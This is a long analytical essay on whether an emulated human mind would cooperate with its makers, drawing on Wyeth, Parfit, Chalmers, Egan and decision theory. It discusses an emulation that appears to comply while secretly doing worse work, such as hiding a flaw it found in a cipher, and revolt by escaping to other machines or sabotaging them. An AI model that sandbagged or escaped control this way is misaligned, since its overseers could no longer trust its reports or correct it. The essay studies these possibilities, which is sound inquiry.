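# Would an Emulated Human Mind Cooperate with Its Makers?

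## What an emulated mind is and what cooperation would mean

Whole brain emulation means running a software model of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. The resulting mind is an emulation, which many writers call an "upload" and some call an "em". The original is the person whose brain supplied the data, and the maker is whoever creates or runs the emulation. Nobody has emulated a human brain. If somebody did, the emulation would start with the original's memories, loyalties and grievances. It would run on a computer that other people might control, and it would have to decide how far to go along with what they wanted.

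Some people want emulations because they expect good behaviour from them. Michael Andregg runs Eon Systems, a San Francisco start-up that hopes to upload human beings. Andregg (2026), in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, writes that a good upload would be "most importantly aligned", with the values, relationships and moral intuitions of the person it came from. This describes alignment with the original person, which doesn't settle whether the upload would also serve a company or government that ran it. In the essay *Building Brains on a Computer* (January 2026), Schons recalls taking up the subject in the hope that human thought and behaviour could make AI safer, but is now less certain of that because AI is developing so fast.

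### From brain to program

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) divides brain emulation into three stages. Researchers first record a living brain, using implanted electrodes or microscopes that detect fluorescent signals from active neurons, to learn when its cells fire and in response to what. Then they map it, which requires a dead brain. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick and photograph each one under an electron microscope. AI software traces the neurons and their synapses (the junctions where one neuron signals to another) through the images, and people correct its errors. The finished wiring diagram is called a connectome.

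In the third stage, programmers represent each neuron by equations. Simple equations add up a neuron's inputs and make it fire when the total reaches a threshold, while elaborate ones also track the channels that let ions through its membrane. The programmers adjust the numbers in these equations until the model reproduces the recordings. Then they connect the model to a robotic or virtual body, so that it can sense and act, and run it.

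Since mapping destroys the tissue, an emulation made this way would have no living original. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, calls this destructive uploading and describes two alternatives. In gradual uploading, tiny devices replace the neurons one at a time. Nondestructive uploading would leave the original alive, so anyone who hopes for a copy as an assistant would need this kind. It requires imaging a living brain in fine detail, and Chalmers saw no technology on the horizon that could do so.

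Once a mind is a program, whoever controls the computer can do four things to it that nobody can do to a body. They can copy it as often as the hardware allows. They can pause it for a second or a century, and it would notice only that the clock had jumped. They can change its speed. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China ran a simulation with as many neurons as a human brain at 1/120th of natural speed, so five minutes of brain time took about ten hours. Andregg expects uploads to run faster than biological brains; at a hundred times natural speed, a mind would live through a year in under four days. Finally, they can restart it from a saved snapshot, which yields an identical mind each time. A maker who disliked the answer to a request could go back to the snapshot and ask again in different words, and the restarted emulation would have no memory of the first attempt.

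A model of a person need not copy the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues, following a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, call a model a simulation if it matches a system's outputs, and an emulation only if it produces them through the same internal causes. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary, which may capture the writer's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent one, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that there was none. A model of this kind, trained or prompted to answer as a particular person would, is a behavioural replica.

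The difference matters here because the hard cases have no precedent. A replica of a loyal employee may answer familiar requests loyally because the record it learned from is full of loyal answers. But that record doesn't show how she would react to learning that the firm had started forty copies of her. A faithful emulation would reach its answer the way she would. However, faithfulness comes in degrees, and Zanichelli and colleagues stress that a model can qualify as an emulation and still be a poor match for the brain it models.

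### Makers and responses

An emulation might help one kind of maker and resist another. Sometimes the maker is the person who was copied, such as a cryptographer who copies herself to get more work done. The two start with the same wishes, which can lead to conflict as well as cooperation. Chalmers imagines a man, Dave, whose nondestructive upload leaves two conscious beings, BioDave and DigiDave. Chalmers writes that it is natural to hold that Dave's possessions and friends belong to BioDave, but DigiDave also remembers acquiring them.

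The copy feels less attached to an employer or laboratory than to its original, so they must rely on contracts, pay or interest in the work. A state can also use law, force and appeals to patriotism. The original, an employer and a state may all make requests of the same emulation. The cryptographer's copy might gladly finish the original's half-written paper and do routine work for the firm that pays for the servers, but refuse to break into a foreign ministry's mail for the government.

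Compliance is doing what the maker asks, for whatever reason. Cooperation is willingly working towards the maker's aims, which may include objecting to particular orders. The most favourable case is an emulation that shares the maker's aim and would pursue it unasked. A less favourable case is an emulation that has other aims but wants the maker to succeed, so it volunteers ideas and points out mistakes. In grudging compliance, the emulation does what the request specifies and little else, usually for an instrumental reason such as pay, safety or continued running. The emulation may also refuse openly, or appear to comply while doing worse work than it could. For example, the cryptographer's copy might find a flaw in the cipher but report that the cipher looks sound. Revolt is an attempt to take control away from the maker, for instance by escaping to other machines or sabotaging the ones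 it runs on.

These responses are hard to rank from good to bad. An emulation that argues against an order and declines to carry it out may still be cooperating, like a hospital doctor who refuses to give a dangerous dose. A maker who sees only the finished work may not be able to tell willing cooperation from quiet underperformance for a long time.

### Whether anyone is there

People can discuss all this without settling whether an emulation would have experiences, because whether the cryptographer's copy would hide the flaw is a question about behaviour. Chalmers argues that complete knowledge of a system's physical structure might reveal everything about its behaviour and still leave open whether there is anything it is like to be that system. Conscious or not, a copy with the same causal organisation as the original would say that it is conscious, as she does, and would show the same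 resentment if neglected. Consciousness matters for whether the emulation can be wronged. On most moral views, a maker who runs a thousand copies to exhaustion harms them only if they are conscious, but in that case the maker has done something terrible and the copies' complaints of mistreatment are true.

Chalmers leans towards functionalism, the view that consciousness depends on a system's causal structure and not on its material. He imagines replacing a person's neurons one by one with computer parts that respond to every input exactly as the neurons did, so her behaviour never changes. Her consciousness must then vanish at a single step, fade over many, or stay. If it vanished suddenly, replacing one neuron, or even part of one, would have ended it, which seems extremely unlikely. If it faded, she would at some stage have lost much of her experience, such as all colour, while functioning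 normally and insisting that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds it hard to believe that a conscious being could be so wrong about its own mind, and concludes that she would still be fully conscious after every neuron had been replaced. The argument assumes that computers can duplicate what neurons do. A philosopher who thinks consciousness is essentially biological can also accept that hers would fade, strange as that is.

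The neuroscientist Karl Friston told Gizmodo that inferring experience from a simulation is "a category error". Anil Seth, also a neuroscientist, compares it to expecting a computer that simulates a rainstorm to be wet inside. Chalmers answers that wetness depends on more than organisation, but that some properties depend on organisation alone (a simulated computer really is a computer), and that consciousness is one of them.

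Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, raises a different doubt that also bears on behaviour. He accepts that a belief may be whatever plays a belief's role, but thinks it far less clear that the same holds for experiences and motivational states. If those depend on the brain's chemistry, copying its wiring diagram, or connectome, will not reproduce them. This is mainly a problem for plans that rely on the connectome alone, and Zanichelli and colleagues want molecular data too. But if a copy had the original's beliefs and different motives, we could not use what we know of the original to predict whether the copy would cooperate.

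### The technology in late 2026

According to Schons, an emulation needs at least the brain's wiring, some cells other than neurons, modulatory systems such as hormones, accurate neural activity, and plasticity (the changes in connections through which brains learn). No existing model of any animal has all of these. Recordings of neural activity are limited even for tiny animals. The best recordings of the roundworm *C. elegans* capture about half of its 302 neurons, for minutes at a time.

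Brain maps are further along. The largest so far, which Januszewski and Jain (2026) announced in September in *A connectomics milestone*, covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly, with more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million synaptic connections. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. The largest piece of one mapped down to its synapses is about a cubic millimetre, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that people had fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Images of a whole human brain would fill at least two zettabytes, or two trillion gigabytes. Januszewski and Jain write that modelling the whole brain "remains out of reach". According to University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy of the human brain?*, Ruohan Zhang and colleagues conclude in a 2026 review that mapping every synapse is far beyond what is technically or economically feasible,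 and that the limit is how much of a living brain anyone can measure.

The Fudan simulation, for example, had the right number of neurons, but its builders had to extrapolate the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain, which was far too coarse to show single cells. They also had to cut the synapses to an average of 600 per neuron, a fifth to a tenth of the real figure.

Costs are falling quickly, though. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that mapping a mouse brain would take up to 17 years and that proofreading by humans alone would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Schons now sees a path to mapping one in about five years for $100 million, using methods that swell the tissue and colour-code its neurons, and AI that does most of the tracing. If that trend continues, Schons finds it plausible that people alive today will see a human emulation, probably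 within a few decades rather than a few years. The Allen Institute, a Seattle research centre, gives a similar estimate. Sandberg's 2014 forecast, which Mandelbaum cites, gave a 50% chance by 2064.

On 8 March 2026, Andregg announced that Eon had already uploaded a fruit fly. A video showed a virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to groom and then eating. According to Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), the company had joined a published model of the fly's brain, with about 140,000 simplified neurons, to a published model of its body. Every 15 milliseconds, the program converts events in the virtual world into activity in sensory neurons and computes the brain model's response. It then reads a few of the neurons that carry commands to the body and turns their activity into instructions such as "turn" or "groom". Controllers trained to imitate real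 flies move the legs. Eon's engineers chose the links between brain and body partly by hand. The neuron model has no plasticity, so the fly cannot form long-term memories, as Andregg acknowledges. Hunger, arousal and other internal states are largely missing.

Outside scientists rejected the word "uploaded". *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a post in the newsletter Preserving Hope, makes the basic objection that a script with three rules (groom if dusty, eat if there is sugar, otherwise walk) could replace the brain model and produce much the same video. The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* reports that Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington connected a simulated roundworm nervous system to the fly's body and trained the combination to walk, which showed how little a walking fly proves. Srinivas Turaga, of the Janelia research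 campus in Virginia, suspects that a random network would work as well, and says that Eon has not published enough for anyone to check.

Alexander Bates, who studies fly brains at Harvard, told The Verge that the claim was not credible and that Eon had never explained its figure of "91% behavior accuracy" (Hart, *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer*, 2026). In the same article, Andregg stood by the claim and added that he and his collaborators think the fly is conscious in a limited sense. Eon's head of engineering, Philip Shiu, conceded to The Transmitter that it is "not a full blown copy of a fly".

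The new male connectome prompted another round of demonstrations in September, when hobbyists posted videos of fly brains playing computer games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Mineault (2026) examined the demonstrations whose code was available, found that most did not run the whole loop from sensation to movement, and concluded that nobody has uploaded a fly.

Eon's fly cannot form lasting memories, and for the question of cooperation this matters more than its borrowed legs. A creature without such memories cannot keep a promise made last week or hold a grudge about it, so the fly has no bearing on whether an emulated person would do either. All evidence about human emulations is indirect. Some of it is argument from what an emulation would be by definition. Some comes from how human beings respond to promises, wages and threats, and applies only as far as the copy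 remains like a human being. Behavioural replicas, which contain no copied brain, add evidence about how well a model can predict a person's answers.

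## The case that a copy would help the person it came from

A copy and its original share one life until the scan, so the copy wakes up wanting most of what the original wants, without any training or persuasion. Cole Wyeth (2025), who works on the theory of AI alignment, builds on this fact in *Alignment as uploading with more steps*. He argues that a more capable mind can be aligned with a less capable one, in the sense of wanting what the other wants, and he calls his argument an existence proof. Suppose we scan a person's brain without harming her and run the emulation faster than her brain runs. The emulation can then do far more thinking in a day than she can. If it still wants what she wants, it is an example of such alignment, and one example is enough to show that this is possible.

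The proof needs a premise about psychology, which Wyeth bases on introspection. He cares about future versions of himself about equally whether they run on neurons or on chips, and he expects this to stay almost as true after a split. He believes that as an emulation he would feel a strong sentimental attachment to his original and would not scheme against him, even while running much faster. He half-seriously practises for this by not squashing bugs. He also expects that the original would root for the more competent copy. Both would want to prevent human extinction, settle a famous open problem in mathematics and protect the same family and friends, and each would want to be personally involved. Wyeth calls this last wish "a bit slippery" because it isn't clear how far the copy's involvement would satisfy the original, but he thinks it would to a substantial degree.

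This is one man's prediction of how he would feel in a situation nobody has been in. He is also unusually keen on the idea, since he writes that he would like to live in a world of competing human emulations. Someone repelled by the thought of a duplicate might predict something very different, and her copy would share her revulsion.

### Caring a little and caring completely

Wyeth divides his general claim, which he calls upload sufficiency, into a weak and a strong version. Weak upload sufficiency holds that a typical emulation cares "at least a little bit" about its original. He is confident of this and says he has never seen a solid argument against it, but for now he declines to defend it further. Strong upload sufficiency holds that near-perfect alignment between the two is possible. In its most demanding form, the emulation would act as an agent for the desires the original had before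 the scan and give its own welfare no special weight. Wyeth believes that the strong claim "approximately holds for some but not all humans". He thinks some people are sentimental enough that their copies would act as the original's "slave" in the vast majority of circumstances. Since the strong claim covers only some people, an original who relied on it would need to know beforehand that she was one of them.

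To illustrate the weak claim, Wyeth imagines an emulation that becomes a singleton, a single agent in control of the whole world. The emulation is a copy of a randomly chosen, psychologically normal person, and it has a comfortable virtual environment and secure hardware. Wyeth thinks the copy would very probably want its original to survive. It would remove dangers to her, guard her carefully, and grant her privileges chosen with some wisdom to improve her life. If it later built improved versions of itself and one of them took her apart for raw materials, that would be the result of the copy's mistake, not something it wanted.

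The example is an easy case for the weak claim, because an agent that owns the world can keep one woman safe while giving up almost nothing. Even faint affection would be enough. Faint affection matters much less when two people want the same thing and only one can have it. The copy in the example also decides for itself what would be good for the original. She is safe but not in charge, and the weak claim doesn't imply that the copy would do anything she asked.

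Wyeth describes some cases that count against his own view. Torture could make almost any emulation act against its original, although he thinks such outcomes can be very rare. If an original forced the copy to work constantly for no reward, the copy might try to break out and steal the original's life, which it would think of as taking back its own. An emulation that ran 10,000 times faster than everything around it might go insane, since one day outside would feel like 27 years to it. Wyeth thinks any basically competent scheme would avoid this last problem, and he says he would never exploit his own copy.

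That makes the copy's goodwill depend on how the original behaves. The cryptographer who copies herself is in a worse position than Wyeth, because she made the copy to get more work done. She may not think of this as exploitation, but the copy will remember having evenings and weekends off and will notice if it no longer gets them.

### Wishes that refer to the wisher

Even a well-treated copy can want something that its original also wants for herself. Wyeth thinks that whether an emulation is good enough by the original's own values depends a lot on how indexical those values are. An indexical value refers to its holder, such as the wish that I, not just someone like me, should live in my house. Stuart Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, explains how such values divide identical minds. Two nationalists may both believe "my country right or wrong"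 and still want opposite things because they live in different countries. Similarly, two selfish copies may both think "everything to me!" but disagree about which states of the world are better, because each wants the gain for herself.

Let V(w, x) be how good outcome w is from the point of view of person x, given a fixed set of wishes. A perfect scan copies V but not x, because the copy and the original are different people. They will rank all outcomes identically if V doesn't depend on x. If it does, they can rank outcomes in opposite orders even though the scan is perfect.

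Suppose the cryptographer has three wishes: that malaria end, that her daughter thrive, and that she live in her own house.

The wish about malaria doesn't refer to her, so the copy and the original have no conflict over it. They may come to disagree about whether bed nets or vaccines work better, but neither gains anything by being the one who pays for them. Armstrong describes an agent with only wishes like this, who is devoted to a single cause and treats her own life as secondary. Copies of such an agent would cooperate completely, but out of loyalty to the cause and not to each other. If the original lost interest in malaria and decided to spend her money on herself, her copy would side with the malaria patients. Wyeth concedes a related point about effective altruists, people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. If they were truly selfless, they would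 be roughly aligned with one another without copying, and a copy of a friend might do as well as a copy of oneself.

The wish about the daughter contains the word "my", but it refers to the same girl for both women, whereas the nationalists' "my country" refers to two countries. Both women would pay for her operation, and each would tell the other if the school rang with bad news. But few parents want only that their child should thrive. They also want to be the one who reads to her and hears about her day. Her childhood has a limited number of evenings, and a copy that lives on a server can talk to her on a screen but can't collect her from school. She may not welcome a second mother, either. *Replication Ethics* (2017) notes that it could be upsetting to find a friend or lover duplicated, and a duplicated parent seems at least as bad. So the two women would share the larger aim but compete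 for a place in the girl's life, as divorced parents often do, sometimes amicably.

The wish about the house puts the copy and the original in direct conflict. The copy remembers choosing the house and paying for it, so an outcome in which only the original lives there is good for the original and bad for the copy. A more accurate scan makes this worse, because the copy's wish for that particular house is closer to the original's. A virtual house might satisfy a copy who mainly liked the kitchen and the view, but not one who wanted to be in her own street among her own neighbours. Chalmers observes that if a person survives equally as the biological continuer and the digital one, this raises uncomfortable questions about whether the two have the same rights.

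This last conflict could be resolved in two ways. The original might come to count the copy's successes as her own, which is roughly what Wyeth means by "re-center" when he says it must be possible to re-center a person's values on her emulation. This might work for a wish to prove theorems, since she could be content that a version of her will be proving them in a thousand years. Alternatively, the copy might want the original, rather than itself, to have the house. The most demanding version of strong upload sufficiency requires this, and the copy would have to give up what it remembers as its own home. Wyeth says that re-centring can fail for people whose values are highly indexical. He also argues that minds like ours naturally form values that refer to themselves, because they have to reason about themselves as part of the world. He wants to solve mathematical problems himself for the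 next ten thousand years, not just to have somebody solve them. If he is right, almost everyone has some wishes like the one about the house, though people may differ in how many they have and how strong those wishes are.

### What fission shows about concern for a copy

The philosopher Derek Parfit's work offers a better defence of caring about a copy than one man's feelings. His paper *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters* asks what we really care about when we hope to survive. In his case My Division, he is one of identical triplets, and an accident fatally injures his body and his brothers' brains. Surgeons divide his brain and put half into each brother's body. Both people who wake up have his character and seem to remember his life. Philosophers call this fission.

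Parfit argues that he would have survived if the surgeons had moved his whole brain into one brother's body. People have survived with half of their brain destroyed, so he would also have survived if the surgeons had moved one half and destroyed the other. In My Division they save the other half too. His relation to each of the two resulting people is exactly what it would have been if only that one had woken up, so it must contain everything that matters in survival. "How could a double success be a failure?" he asks. But the two are clearly different people, who could live at opposite ends of the earth, or meet years later over a game of tennis and fail to recognise each other. He can't be identical to both, and there is no reason why he should be one rather than the other. Parfit concludes that the best description is that he is neither, and that this hardly matters. What matters is psychological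 continuity, the overlapping chain of memories, intentions and traits that links a person to later people. He has that with both, so he should regard dividing as about as good as ordinary survival. Regarding it as death would be like thinking that a drug that doubled your years of life would kill you.

Parfit's thought experiment relies on surgery that he admits is impossible, but the reasoning also applies to a scan that leaves the brain intact. Chalmers thinks that people who hope to survive as uploads do best to treat nondestructive uploading as fission. On this view, the day before her scan, the cryptographer has as much reason to care about what happens to the copy as about what happens to the woman who will walk out of the clinic. If she is about to sign a contract that commits the copy to ten years of dull work, she should feel as she would about doing the work herself.

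Parfit also considers how the two resulting people would get on. If he had always wanted to be both a novelist and a philosopher, each could take up one career, and each would be proud of the other's success, as parents are of their children's. But if he most wanted to write a certain book, it would be pointless for both to write it. The woman he loves would presumably love them both, but couldn't give each of them her undivided attention. He then imagines being torn between an unpleasant duty and a seductive desire, and planning for one of the two to do the duty while the other follows the desire. "Why should he be the one to do my unpleasant duty?" Parfit asks. The man given the duty would be just as reluctant to do it, so the plan only passes the dilemma on to him. This is a serious problem for an original who hopes to hand the tedious half of her work to a copy, because the copy would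 find it just as tedious as she does.

Elsewhere Parfit describes a copy who does behave well. A machine scans him and sends his blueprint to Mars, where another machine builds a replica, but the scan damages his heart and leaves him a few days to live. The replica assures him by video that he will love his wife, care for the children with her and finish his book, which consoles Parfit a little. The replica can take over this life because the man on Earth will soon be dead. The cryptographer intends to go on living in her house, so her copy could not take over her life in the same way.

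A critic might say that none of this helps a person whose ambition is that *I* be a successful novelist. Parfit replies that this critic assumes there is a deep fact about whether one of the resulting people is really the original person. He denies that there is any such fact, so nothing important can depend on which of them we call "me". That may be a good reason for such a person to change her ambition, but it doesn't show that she will, and a copy would act on the wishes it had, not the ones a sound theory of identity would recommend. Philosophers disagree about the theory, and copies of them would start out with the same disagreements. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, which Chalmers reports, 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives teletransportation into new matter, and 31% the view that she dies.

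### From my future self to my copy

Parfit's argument gives a person about to be scanned a reason to care about the copy. But cooperation requires the copy to care about the original, which doesn't follow from the argument.

Suppose the scan takes place on Monday. On Monday the cryptographer cares about her future self, and if Parfit is right, she should care about both of the women who will exist on Tuesday. The scanner copies this attitude along with everything else. So on Tuesday the copy cares about the copy who will exist on Wednesday, and the original cares about the original who will exist on Wednesday. Neither woman is the other's future self, so neither woman's self-concern extends to the other. *Personal Identity* (Parfit, 1971) defines psychological continuity as running in one direction of time, so the two people who result from a division are each continuous with the person who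 divided but not with each other.

The copy can still look back on its original as a past self. One of Wyeth's readers objected that his own values had changed over ten years, so a fast copy would soon diverge from its original. Wyeth answered that he feels protective and affectionate towards himself as he was 10 or 15 years ago, and can hardly imagine hating that man enough to let him be killed. This is better evidence than concern for one's future self, because the original belongs to the copy's past. Many people would probably report similar feelings.

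Affection for a past self is still weak evidence that a copy would help its original, mainly because a past self makes no demands and is easy to be fond of. The original is alive, has changed in her own way since the copy was made, and holds the legal identity. People who feel tenderly towards their earlier selves also seldom carry out those selves' wishes. The same reader pointed out that Wyeth at four or five would have wanted him to spend far more on sweets and toys. Wyeth replied that he still wants to play with swords, and that adults change much less than children do. Even so, looking back with affection supports at most the weak claim that the copy would not want its original to come to harm. It gives little support to the idea that the copy would work for her.

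Wyeth needs the copy to be attached to the original as a particular person, separately from any concern for herself. Armstrong mentions a similar case, in which a duplicate is altruistic towards her other copies and nobody else. Some people may well turn out like this. But nobody has yet had a copy to be attached to, so the feeling would have to arise after the scan or come from deliberate practice before it. Wyeth says he feels sentimental about his original when he imagines not knowing which of the two he will become. On Monday that feeling is sensible, because either woman might be the one who needs kindness. By Tuesday the copy knows which one she is, and whether she stands by what she felt on Monday depends on how far people can commit themselves in advance.

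In *Permutation City*, the novelist Greg Egan (1994) imagines a copy who tries to quit and an original who has trapped him. Fiction isn't evidence about what emulations would do, but the book's opening illustrates the problem. In 2045 Paul Durham wakes and realises that he is a Copy, the fifth he has made of himself for his own research. The first four shut themselves down within fifteen minutes of subjective time. He remembers volunteering, and expecting to devote himself to the work, content that his other self was free. Instead he thinks about the man outside, who lives in his apartment, spends his money and sleeps with Elizabeth. When he tries to shut himself down too, he finds that the exit doesn't work. In a friendly note, the original explains that he couldn't afford another scan, so he had somebody disable the exit after this one.

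Durham's Copy first thinks that he can't have been so callous, and he is sure he would never have done it to anyone else. Then he realises that while preparing for the scan, he had secretly taken comfort in expecting to be the one who stayed outside. Once the scan was over, the original no longer shared the Copy's future and had no more reason to fear it. The original could even describe what he did as self-control. Parfit would tell him the day before the scan that he was making a mistake, but this is how Egan's Durham feels, and the Copy recognises the feeling because he would have felt the same.

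The Copy offers to help the original as a collaborator, "an equal partner", but refuses to be a guinea pig. The original agrees at once, perhaps too quickly, and adds that they both want answers to the same questions. Judging by the excerpt, any cooperation between them will rest on curiosity about the experiment and very little on affection. This curiosity resembles the wish about malaria because either man's success would answer the question for both. Egan could just as easily have written a devoted pair of Durhams, and a reader who finds this pair more believable has learned something about her own expectations.

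### Loyalty to one person

If these doubts are unfounded and copies would be devoted to their originals, other people might have cause for alarm. A commenter on Wyeth's essay describes meeting a chief executive who was charming, good with people and almost completely amoral. The commenter fears that an emulation perfectly aligned with such a man would be dangerous, and has the same fear about people who are decent in most respects but whose highest value is to control how others behave. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) assumes that an emulation inherits the traits of the person it came from and is then shaped by its own experiences. If so, a more faithful copy of a ruthless person would also be more ruthless.

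Wyeth replies that this is a much smaller risk than the one people already face from unaligned AI. He proposes emulating more than ten people, at least after the technology has been well tested, and eventually perhaps everyone. If some turned out to be "evil sociopaths", the others could band together and enforce norms, as humans do now. That works only if the others are strong enough, and it doesn't protect against a single emulation that gets far ahead of everyone else.

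The executive might not be safe either. If someone places no value on other people, and his copy knows that it is a different person, the copy would be a rival with his talents and no scruples about using them against him. This isn't a counterexample to Wyeth's weak claim, which concerns psychologically normal people. But it suggests that copies are likely to be most loyal to originals who are kind.

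A copy's loyalty to its original doesn't benefit a laboratory or an employer. If the cryptographer's copy is devoted to her, it has a reason to finish her paper and look after her daughter, but not to fix bugs in the software of the company that owns the server. Wyeth himself says he believes only in alignment between one person and one emulation, not in "human values" that an emulation might serve on everyone's behalf. Another commenter fears that people will run private servers full of emulations and do whatever they like to them undetected. Such an operator might be a stranger to all the copies, whose fondness for their originals would not make them fond of him.

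The cryptographer may have liked her employer, and if so the copy will like it too, at least at first. That loyalty is separate from the copy's loyalty to her, and part of it probably rested on a salary that now goes into the original's account. Or the original, if she survived the scan, might ask the copy to help the firm as a favour to her. This could work well for years, but the firm would depend on her goodwill as well as the copy's, and she could withdraw hers at any time. If she and the firm fell out, say over who owns the patents on the copy's work, the firm would have a copy devoted to her running on its own computers.

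So an employer needs another way to secure the copy's cooperation, and the natural time to seek one is before the scan, when the person can still refuse.

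## Promises and consent given before copying

An employer who wants a copy's labour could ask for a promise before the scan. Suppose a firm offers the cryptographer a fee to have her copy do a long, dull job. She accepts, and resolves to do the work if she wakes as the copy. The copy will remember making this resolution and meaning it.

Suppose the fee is worth 10 to the original, and the work is worth −3 to the copy because of boredom and lost time. The firm runs the copy only if it predicts that the copy will work. If it predicts a refusal, the original gets 0, and we can score the copy that never runs as 0 too. Before the scan, the cryptographer thinks she is equally likely to wake as the original or the copy. She therefore expects an average of ½ × 10 − ½ × 3 = 3.5 if she is someone who will keep the promise and 0 if she isn't, so she signs. But when the copy wakes on the firm's server,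 the fee has already gone into someone else's account, so the copy loses 3 if it works and nothing if it refuses.

The equal chance needs some defence. The philosopher Pruss (2023) imagines being cloned with all his memories. He thinks it obvious that he should afterwards give probability 1/2 to being the original, since he and the clone have the same evidence and exactly one of them is the original. Before the scan, the cryptographer may not accept those odds. Chalmers describes closest-continuer theories, on which a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to her. If her body survives, that is the woman who walks out of the clinic. If the cryptographer believes this, she is certain that she will wake as the original, so she values the promise at the full 10 and regards the 3 as someone else's burden. If she follows Parfit and cares about both women, the fee still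 outweighs the work. She will want to sign on any of these views. The closest-continuer view makes her most eager to sign, but it also gives her the least right to promise the labour, because it implies that a different person will do it.

### What decision theorists would tell the copy

Under causal decision theory, an agent chooses the act that causes the best outcome. A copy that reasons this way refuses to work, because it is already running and working would cause it to lose 3 and gain nothing. Under evidential decision theory, an agent chooses the act it would be happiest to learn that it had chosen. A copy that reasons this way also refuses, because it already knows that it is the copy, so learning that it had worked would mean learning that it had lost 3.

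Under Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, an agent should follow the rule that looked best before it learned which situation it was in. *another attempt to explain udt* describes the underlying idea as "You're all your copies at once." Before the agent knows whether it is the copy, the rule "work if you are the copy" is worth 3.5 and "refuse" is worth 0. The copy should therefore work, even though it knows it is now on the losing side.

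These conclusions assume that the copy cares only about itself. If it also cares about the original, and counts each unit of the original's gain as w units of its own, then working has a net value to it of 10w − 3. Even a causal reasoner would then work without a promise when w is above 0.3.

The usual argument for keeping such promises comes from Parfit's hitchhiker. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) discusses a version in which a traveller is dying in the desert and a driver offers her a lift if she will withdraw $1,000 in the city and hand it over. The driver can't enforce this but detects lies with 99% accuracy, and being left behind would be as bad for the traveller as losing $1,000,000. Once in the city, a causal reasoner would not pay because she has nothing to gain by it, and an evidential reasoner would not pay because she would count the payment as bad news.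 Both know this about themselves in the desert, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves them there. If the driver misjudges 1% of those who will pay and 1% of those who won't, a traveller who will pay expects to lose $10,990 and one who won't expects to lose $990,000.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the traveller should pay. Under their own theory, functional decision theory, an agent chooses the output of its decision procedure that would have the best results, counting everything that depends on that output. In this case, that includes the driver's judgement of what the traveller will do. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) analyses the theory as updatelessness combined with an unusual notion of causation.

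The firm resembles the driver, and the copy resembles the traveller who has reached the city. However, the traveller who pays is alive and $1,000 poorer, which is far better for her than if the driver had distrusted her. The copy that works ends at −3, which is worse for it than never running. If the copy valued being awake at 5, it would end at 2, and its position would be like the traveller's. But we would then have to argue that a life on a company's server is worth having, and that bringing someone into existence can benefit her.

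With the original numbers, the cryptographer's case is closer to counterfactual mugging. In that problem, a predictor tosses a coin. If it lands heads, he pays you a large sum, provided he predicts that you would have given him a small one on tails. The coin lands tails, and he asks for the small sum. An updateless agent pays because it follows the rule that was worth choosing before the toss, when heads and tails had equal weight. Many people who would happily pay the driver will feel that this goes too far, since they would have gained only if the coin had landed heads. In the cryptographer's case the gain did happen, but it went to another woman, which is some comfort to the copy only if it is fond of her.

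### When the two women stop being twins

Another defense of the promise relies on how alike the two women are. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms and each choose to cooperate or defect. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If they choose differently, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. A causal reasoner defects because doing so gets her $1,000 more whatever her twin does. Her twin reasons the same way, so both leave with $1,000. An evidential reasoner cooperates because her cooperating is strong evidence that her twin has cooperated too. A functional reasoner cooperates because the same reasoning is going on in both rooms and must produce the same choice.

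The argument also works for larger groups. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* adapts a game in which twenty people who think alike each send in a letter, either C or D. Sending C gives each other player $2, and sending D gives the sender $5. Everyone gets $38 if all send C, but only $5 if all send D. Oesterheld argues that a player who cares only about her own money should send C, because the others will probably reason as she does.

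Such cooperation doesn't need updatelessness, which means ignoring what you have observed when you decide. As *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* notes, updatelessness makes no difference in the twin version of an ordinary game. This is because neither twin has seen anything that distinguishes her from the other.

The copy and the original are twins of this kind only briefly. Suppose that after the scan the firm keeps them in identical-looking rooms and offers each a switch that will bind her to do the job if she is the copy. The original's switch isn't connected to anything. An evidential reasoner expects the woman in the other room to do whatever she does. If she presses, she has an even chance of being the original with a working copy or the copy with a job to do, so pressing has an expected value of 3.5. A selfish causal reasoner doesn't press, because pressing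 does nothing if she is the original and leaves her 3 worse off if she is the copy.

Uncertainty about who she is does help a causal reasoner in some cases. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, begin with Newcomb's problem. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box if he predicted that the chooser would leave behind a visible $1,000, and has otherwise left the box empty. A causal reasoner normally takes both the box and the $1,000. But if she thinks there is an even chance that she is a simulation the predictor is running to make his prediction, leaving the $1,000 is worth ½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000, or $499,500, more to her than taking it. This works because the simulated chooser wants the real one to get the money, a wish that the cryptographer's copy, if selfish, doesn't share.

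Then somebody tells the women which is which. For a selfish person, the advice at each stage is as follows.

| | Before the scan | Awake, not yet told which she is | Told that she is the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Bind herself to work | Don't press the switch | Refuse |
| Evidential | Bind herself to work | Press the switch | Refuse |
| Updateless | Bind herself to work | Press the switch | Work |

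The evidential reasoner changes her mind at the last stage because the original no longer has a choice that corresponds to the copy's. The original only has to collect the fee, so the copy can't treat its own decision to work as good news about what the original will do.

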